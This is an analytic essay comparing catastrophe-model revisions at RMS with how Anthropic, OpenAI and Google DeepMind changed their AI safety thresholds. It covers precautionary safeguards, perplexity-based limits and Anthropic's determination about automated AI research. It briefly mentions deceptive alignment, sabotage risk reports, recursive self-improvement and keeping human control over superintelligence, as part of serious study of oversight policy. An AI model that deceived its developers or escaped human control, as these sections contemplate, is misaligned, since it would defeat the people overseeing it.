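A fair test of a revision is whether its size matched the evidence behind it, regardless of what happened next. For all hurricanes, the Bermuda panel's estimate of 2.1 landfalls a year was a little over halfway from the long-run average of 1.7 to the recent average of 2.4, which is roughly what a sensible mix of long and short records would give. For major hurricanes, the panel adopted the recent average of 0.9. Major hurricanes are rarer, so their recent average is less reliable, and the panel arguably should have moved less for them. Going halfway would have given a rate of about 0.78, an increase of 18% instead of 36%.

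This suggests that RMS overcorrected for major hurricanes, even judging by what was known at the time. The case isn't conclusive, because research published in 2005 had found that the most severe storms were becoming a larger share of storms worldwide, which was a reason to raise their rate by more.

The market's response is harder to defend, because companies following the evidence would have responded to decreases as well as increases. Reinsurers used the higher numbers before RMS had finished the model, but they were much less eager to use the lower ones. In October 2008 RMS asked seven experts to rank 39 forecasting models by distributing tiddlywinks among them. The resulting rate of major landfalls fell from 0.9 to 0.8, which reversed more than a third of the 2006 increase. RMS gave clients the lower figures in April 2009, too late for many of that year's contracts, and a broker told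 St. John that many underwriters "set aside" the change. RMS denied treating increases and decreases differently.

Roger Pielke, one of the seven experts, later ranked the 39 models with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer as the panel. He was already a critic of the forecasts, but his experiment suggests that the result depended much more on which models RMS listed than on the experts' judgement.

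Outsiders can make these comparisons only because RMS published its rates and much of its method. An organisation that wants to be able to tell overcorrection from bad luck should write down, before the outcome is known:

- the old and new estimates, with a range for each and the main evidence on both sides
- how it chose its experts, and what each of them estimated before hearing the others
- how much of any change in its limits comes from the new estimate and how much from extra caution
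- which future results would make it revise again, and how likely each result is under the old and new models.

The last entry would have been especially useful to RMS in 2006. If the company had recorded then that five years without a major landfall would count against its new rate by about 3 to 1, the argument in 2011 would have been much shorter. For an AI developer that adds safeguards early, a year without successful attacks might mean that the safeguards worked rather than that the threat was small. The developer therefore needs to record how many attempted attacks it expects, as well as how many successful ones.

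RMS later did something close to this in *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018), which explained to clients in February how the coming season would affect the next forecast. If fewer than three major hurricanes formed and none reached the United States, the forecast would stay below the long-run average. A single major US landfall would move it slightly above that average. Clients therefore knew in advance how each storm would affect the model, and RMS had less room to choose an interpretation afterwards.

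### Loosening limits after quiet years

Quiet years can lead to the opposite error, underestimating the hazard. According to AIR Worldwide, Hurricanes Hugo and Andrew both caught insurers unprepared at the end of a period of below-normal activity. At an average of 0.6 major landfalls a year, about one in 20 five-year periods has none, so long lulls will happen even if the hazard never changes.

By 2015 forecasters were suggesting that the busy phase for Atlantic hurricanes was over. Tropical Storm Risk, a British forecasting group, said it had "likely ended" (Artemis, *Atlantic hurricane forecasts continue to signal slow season*, 2015). A researcher told about 150 actuaries that conditions were as hostile to hurricanes as any on record (Insurance Journal, *Is This the End of Active Hurricane Era?*, 2015).

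In February 2017 RMS announced that its five-year rate had fallen below the long-run average for the first time, by 6% for major hurricanes. Its forecast of average annual losses was 16% lower than the previous one. RMS released the model in April, and Harvey struck in August, followed by Irma and Maria.

Those storms don't prove that the 2017 forecast was wrong, because a rate 6% below average makes a disastrous season only slightly less likely. RMS also warned clients against looking only at the average loss. The 250-year loss had fallen by 8%, but it was still 1% above the figure based on long-run rates, because warm water could make the remaining storms stronger. An insurer that sets its limits by rare losses therefore had less reason to loosen them than the 16% figure implied. After the busy seasons that followed, RMS raised its rates again in every region (Waters, 2021, *North Atlantic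 Hurricane Version 21*). The five-year rates are still RMS's default.

Quiet years usually justify only a small response. An insurer that initially thought rates of 0.6 and 0.84 major landfalls a year equally likely would have used their average, 0.72. After five quiet years, its estimate should fall to about 0.66. If its losses follow the curve used earlier, it could then insure about 5% more houses than before at the same chance of ruin. If it treated the lower rate as proven, it would calculate that it could insure about 10% more than before.

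Competition pushes insurers to underprice hurricane risk after quiet years. A company that charges for the long-run risk loses customers to one that prices on recent experience, and until a storm arrives, the cheaper company looks better run. By September 2008, after two very profitable years for reinsurers, their prices were falling even in Florida. Market prices can fall without any change in how often hurricanes strike, so a lower price is no reason to lower a hazard estimate.

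Florida also shows that limits on insurers' risk can loosen even while homeowners pay high premiums based on a higher estimate of the danger. As the large national insurers withdrew, state regulators encouraged small new companies to cover more homes without setting aside more money for claims. These companies relied on reinsurance, and its cost rose from $1.4 billion in 2004 to more than $4 billion in 2009, leaving them little to save. The Pulitzer Prizes' collection reports that by early 2010 the typical insurer of a $350,000 house had less than $750 of its own money behind it, down from $1,300 in 2003. About half a dozen Florida insurers failed in a single year without a hurricane.

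Insurers may also be tempted to overcorrect after the quiet 2026 season. Only one hurricane formed in the Atlantic, compared with seven in an average season, and it had weakened to Category 2 by the time it reached Florida, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) links the calm to a very strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes. Even two seasons without a major US landfall would favour the lower rate by only about 1.6 to 1, and a quiet season with a known, temporary cause should count as weaker evidence.

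## How AI companies have changed their thresholds

Modelling firms overhaul a hurricane model every few years, but AI companies rewrite their safety policies much more often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, including five from 2026, the latest of which is version 3.4. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, most recently version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI issued its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. In a separate document on legal compliance published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

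The table sorts the main changes into the five kinds of revision described earlier. The companies don't label their changes this way, and some entries in the last column are debatable. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's set of safeguards against misuse and theft of its models.

| Change | Old text | New text | Reason given | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: autonomous replication | Reaching the threshold triggers ASL-3 | Reaching a checkpoint prompts more tests and faster preparation | These abilities do not require ASL-3 | New estimate |
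| Anthropic, October 2024: safety buffer | Sixfold buffer below each threshold | Informal estimates of what further scaling would add | Testing is too immature to set a precise buffer | Changed tolerance, in effect |
| Anthropic, October 2024: testing interval | Three months | Six months | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | Changed safeguards |
| Anthropic, October 2024: type of evidence | Tests specified in advance | An argued case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious | New indicator |
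| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security | Excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Theft by staff adds little to the risk | Changed safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026: scope of commitments | Anthropic keeps its own risk acceptable | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | One company cannot control total risk | Changed tolerance |
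| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons | Significant help towards harm far beyond COVID-19 | Replacing rare experts, for harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Closer fit to the threat model | Changed tolerance and new indicator |
| OpenAI, April 2025: release limit | At most "medium" risk after safeguards | "High" capability allowed with sufficient safeguards | Clearer operational guidance | Mostly reworded |
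| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion | A tracked risk with its own levels | Usage rules and monitoring | Other policies will handle it | Changed tolerance, within the framework |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: manipulation | No threshold | A threshold for harmful manipulation | Research on how AI can manipulate people | Changed tolerance |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: early levels | Formal process at critical levels | Assessment and safeguards at earlier "tracked" levels too | Spotting risks sooner | Changed safeguards |

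### Anthropic's first rewrite

Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any AI able to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic openly revised its estimate of the risk, but the changelog gives only the conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how far the estimate fell.

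The sixfold buffer was a safety margin measured in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the method quadruples effective compute. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, and to design its tests so that any model that passed would stay below the threshold even with six times its effective compute. Even if a model barely passed, its effective compute could therefore quadruple before the next test and still leave a 1.5-fold margin.

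Anthropic's policy log (2026) includes a review from October 2024 in which the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because it couldn't predict one confidently with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and it then made this the rule.

Anthropic had a reason to stop relying on a number that nobody can measure, because it gives false assurance. But a safety margin exists to cover uncertainty, so greater uncertainty normally justifies a wider margin. An insurer that distrusts its estimate of the 200-year loss still holds extra capital. Without a fixed buffer, the most capable model the rules allow can be closer to the threshold than before, which in effect loosens the tolerance.

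Anthropic had also completed its latest tests three days late. A better reason than this short delay to double the interval between tests was that, according to the review, some tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Running tests often isn't much use if they underestimate the model.

The longer interval matters more now than it did in 2024. The time horizons that METR measures used to double every seven months, so they grew about 1.8-fold in six. They have recently doubled every 3.6 months, which means they grow about 3.2-fold in six months and 1.8-fold in three. A schedule fixed in months therefore becomes laxer as progress speeds up. Version 3.4 partly addresses this by adding a trigger based on capability. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges significantly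 more capable than those it has already analysed.

Replacing fixed tests with an argued case had the clear advantage of shifting the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it. But outsiders can no longer compare a result with a pass mark set beforehand, and a company in a hurry may find a weak argument more convincing than it would have a year earlier.

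### Splitting company plans from industry recommendations

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. The 24 February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

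The previous version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required, at minimum, protection against theft by state-level attackers before AI could dramatically speed up AI research. The new version recommends that standard to the industry, while Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research. The company weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in future, although, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it did not lower any already in place.

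Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. This depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose three companies each pose a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If one pauses and its risk falls to zero, the total falls from about 3% to 2%. The pause would make things worse only if it pushed the risk from each of the other two above about 1.5%. That could happen if the paused company had been producing safety research that the others used, or persuading governments to regulate. But the policy doesn't estimate this effect, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

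Williams and Freund report a second, more convincing argument. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to pay for expensive safeguards or to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Insurers had a similar incentive when version 11 of the RMS hurricane model raised their estimated losses, and some catastrophe bond issuers switched to another firm's model. Removing the penalty should make it easier to report the risk honestly, but it also means that a report of high risk no longer obliges Anthropic to pause.

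Anthropic's old commitment was already conditional, although some critics accused the company of breaking a promise. A footnote in the second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point, since Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could relax if others lagged behind, and now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The February revision therefore changed its risk tolerance, and Anthropic deserves credit for presenting this as a change of policy rather than a technical correction.

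The same revision removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided that such weapons were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers. If so, the removal reflected a new estimate of the risk. But Anthropic could equally have decided to accept more of that risk, and the text doesn't show which explanation is correct.

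### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has defined its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons in three quite different ways. The 2025 version covered AI that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. The February 2026 version covered AI that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in May 2026 to match its threat model more closely.

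Under the May wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to let this team do the whole job, from design to use, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The harm now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

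The May revision changed which models cross the threshold, as two hypothetical models show. Model A gives a team significant help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a top specialist, so the model crosses only the February threshold. Model B can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, so it crosses only the May threshold.

The revision is therefore stricter about the severity of harm and looser about how much help an AI may give. Whether it is stricter overall depends on which kind of model arrives first. If AI usually gives partial help well before it can replace a specialist, models will often reach the May threshold later than the earlier one. But "functionally substitute" is easier to test than "significantly help", since evaluators can compare a model's work with that of specialists. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty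 by assessing its existing models against both wordings and reporting which, if any, meet only one.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made most of its changes in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. The two labels measure different things, so comparing them can overstate how much OpenAI's tolerance for risk increased. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "High" in the new framework describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds any. A dangerous model with good enough safeguards could in principle pass under either rule.

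The difficulty is defining what counts as good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently" minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance. Without one, the framework was a weak commitment. An insurer's board would have the same complaint about a promise to hold "sufficient" capital that didn't specify an acceptable chance of insolvency, such as 0.5%.

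Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Like Anthropic's footnote, this makes the company's risk tolerance depend on what other developers do, so one careless developer could lead the others to loosen their limits.

The new framework stopped tracking persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in this area. OpenAI said it would rely on monitoring and on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticised the new criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It would be hard to show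 that gradual damage to public debate meets the last condition, and such damage is also hard to measure.

Five months later Google DeepMind made the opposite change and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies probably differed in their tolerance, that is, over which harms belong in a policy about catastrophes. Both were looking at much the same technology, so they are unlikely to have reached opposite conclusions about whether the hazard exists.

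Google DeepMind's first framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). In February 2025 the company added deceptive alignment, the danger that an AI only appears to share its developer's aims (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). In September 2025 it sharpened the definitions of its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, and said the aim was to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025).

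A narrower definition can leave a gap just below the threshold, and version 3.1 partly fills it. The new tracked capability levels require an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, adds that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic, by contrast, had relaxed its security standard for insiders in May 2025. It reasoned that a weapon made with AI help was more likely to come from one of many users who got past the filters than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal a model. This argument about likelihood is reasonable, but a single stolen copy could reach a great many users.

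### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, eight days after narrowing its security standard. The relevant threshold was AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, which was enough to trigger ASL-3 under its policy.

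In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both were cases of precautionary activation, or applying the safeguards for a threshold before anyone has established that a model has crossed it. This changes the safeguards but not the threshold or the tolerance. A.M. Best did something similar when it applied its own multiplier to insurers that had not yet run RMS's new model.

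Whether it is worth applying safeguards before confirming that a model is over the threshold depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model were over the threshold. They are worth having if the chance that it is over exceeds 2%. On these figures, a developer that waited until it was more than 50% sure would be accepting far too much risk. Including the burden on legitimate researchers whose questions the filters block would raise the 2% somewhat.

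Hong and colleagues (2026) later tested part of the two companies' concern in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. The tasks together represented the main steps in producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

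So few people in either group finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, roughly a tripling of the success rate. The result is still evidence against smaller effects. Assuming every underlying success rate was equally likely beforehand, the result is about four times as probable if AI made no difference as it is if AI doubled the chance of success. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a 20% chance. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

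The trial therefore makes it less likely that mid-2025 models gave novices a large advantage in laboratory work. This is useful because concern had been based partly on AI models' good scores on written biology tests. The trial doesn't show what AI adds to the other steps towards a weapon, such as choosing an agent, obtaining materials or planning its use, and it is only weak evidence about people with more training than the participants.

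The trial also cannot show that the companies overcorrected. Anthropic acted before it began and OpenAI acted while it was running, so neither had the result. Even with the result, a developer that regarded a doubling of novices' success as crossing the threshold would still have faced a 20% chance of having crossed it, ten times the 2% in the example. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models they had tested were more than half a year old.

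The result would be a poor reason to remove safeguards from newer models. Anthropic has made its ASL-3 protections a minimum that it will maintain or improve. Google DeepMind's tracked levels make some early action routine, so it depends less on a company deciding to be cautious just before a launch.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold, one that several companies would share. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

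exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Researchers usually plot the pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of the model's perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a 1-in-10 chance has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 1 in 8, its perplexity falls to 8.

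Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to pass a given limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He also published OpenAI's own perplexity figures. He acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

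On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards in place before each increase, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These limits would change over time, and could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

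Perplexity is a useful indicator because it is a single number, developers already calculate it, and it remains informative after models have solved most of the questions in ordinary tests. But nobody can tell from a perplexity of 8 alone how likely a catastrophe is, so developers would still need a threat model to decide where to set the limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model is rewarded for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's objections.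 A limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the extra time to find better ways to train models.

A limit on loss could miss a large gain in capability. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The 22-point gain is about a year and a half of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured on its capabilities index, and a limit on perplexity would not have detected it.

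In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same effect across models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap led companies to shift effort to later stages of training, which might let them improve faster than the 52% figure suggests.

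Companies could also game a limit on perplexity, though that is probably a more manageable problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it assigns that letter zero probability. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices, and Pachocki's post doesn't specify who would make that judgment.

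Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit barred them from using. A company could then apply all those methods at once and jump ahead if it broke the agreement or the limit was relaxed. They still favour the proposal because a temporary delay has some value and companies could add other limits later. Kaplan's objections also seem to support adding other measures to perplexity rather than dropping it. Pachocki himself had listed progress outside pretraining as one weakness of his idea and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements.

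Improvements in later training also complicate OpenAI's plan to loosen the limits over time. If these improvements continue, a fixed perplexity limit will allow more capable models every year, even if no one decides to allow them. Developers would have to tighten the limit regularly to keep the permitted capability constant, and could justify loosening it only if their safeguards had improved more than the models had.

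## A threshold overtaken by events: Anthropic and automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that replaces its researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress. This automated-research threshold was two years old, and Anthropic had reworded it four times. The company singled out such AI because it could bring all the other dangers in the policy closer at once, faster than anyone could test for them or prepare safeguards.

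### Five wordings

The wordings below come from the policy and update log that Anthropic publishes.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | What the wording fixed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | The policy had no threshold for this danger |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that fully automates entry-level research, and AI that dramatically accelerates "effective scaling" | It was unclear which abilities needed more than ASL-3 safeguards |
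| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | The entry-level test, now dropped, had become hard to apply |
| April 2026 | A doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | Some readers thought "doubling" might refer to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | As in April, but only if the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration | It was unclear whether steady or slowing progress could count |

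The July version also sets out two ways to meet the threshold. One is for AI models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a rate of progress that is double both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. AI must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the increase.

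In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not count AI assistance that only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose good ideas were running out and progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI kept it level. AI would have doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, yet models would be improving no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of "recursive self-improvement", in which each AI model speeds up work on the next. That is reasonable for a warning about speed, but half of the company's progress would still depend on AI, which is a reason for closer oversight even if the pace is steady.

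### What it takes to double progress

The policy's example starts with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling the yearly multiple from 9 to 18 would raise the pace to only about 1.3 times the original.

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three times their old pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. In the policy's example,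 multiplying researchers' output by L therefore changes the overall pace by a factor of

½ × (1 + √L)

Doubling productivity speeds up progress by only about 21%, and doubling the speed of progress takes nine times the productivity. Cotra thinks it may now take about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, though she considers this very uncertain.

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure, but they gave their estimates through emoji votes in informal Slack polls. Measures of output can also mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic itself thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

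### The evidence up to August

The first warning came on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the entry-level test. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out a pass with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. If a model crossed this level, the policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the most immediate risks from the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. This was precautionary activation, and a sensible response to a test that no longer gave clear results.

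Later that month, Anthropic argued in its first regular risk report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which had become the main issue by August.

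Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had found signs that AI was accelerating research but that it was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2, an internal model Anthropic did not plan to release, scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. But Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress. A general index can therefore miss much of a gain in the ability that matters most for this threshold.

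In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The private version was less reassuring, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also considered it "plausible" that the overall acceleration exceeded two.

### METR's two reports

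METR published two reports on 5 November, one on the August risk report and one on the pace of Anthropic's research in October. On 12 September, while METR was still gathering evidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani reported.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an "early warning threshold". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

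METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic's public wording was literally accurate, but a reader could easily have thought the company had a comfortable margin.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled comes from the second report. Since October 2025, scores on the company's capability index had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic had also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later speed-up look larger.

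METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that if METR is right, AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7 times. That would satisfy the policy, which requires only that AI be a substantial cause of the doubling.

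Estimates had been rising for weeks. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in Claude Opus 5.5's system card (a developer's published safety assessment) in late September, to about 1.7 in a later card, to METR's 1.9. The last increase came from adding newer internal models, so anyone following only Anthropic's public releases would have seen it later.

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her reading is plausible, but the estimate was about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence could not show whether the pace had passed two.

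### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and revised its account of the threshold in successive versions of its prospectus. The first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warned investors that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. In the same amendment, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and was considering a policy update to preserve human control, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*.

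In the 10 November version, Anthropic removed the line about current models and disclosed that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may explain why the disclosure appeared there first.

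Acting on expected progress avoids the delay built into test scores, but a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. RMS's hurricane forecasts were also controversial, but the company had published its rates, so Karen Clark could compare them with what happened.

### Why Mythos 5.2 got a different answer

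The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, appears to report the opposite finding. Anthropic did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

The two findings are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the determination covers the company's rate of progress, which depends on several models over time, including, in this case, models that did not yet exist. Mythos 5.2 could fall well short of replacing Anthropic's staff and still belong to a series that is improving twice as fast as before.

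The difference matters because some of the policy's requirements depend on whether a model, rather than the company, has met the threshold. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but no model has, that requirement does not yet apply on a literal reading. Anthropic could remove the doubt by letting the company-wide determination trigger the requirement.

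### How long it took

The published dates allow a rough measurement of the lag, on the assumption that the crossing happened by 15 July, as METR thought plausible.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the possible crossing to Anthropic's public risk report | 15 July to 14 August | 30 |
| From the report to disclosure of the determination | 14 August to 10 November | 88 |
| From disclosure to the announcement of a training delay | 10 to 30 November | 20 |

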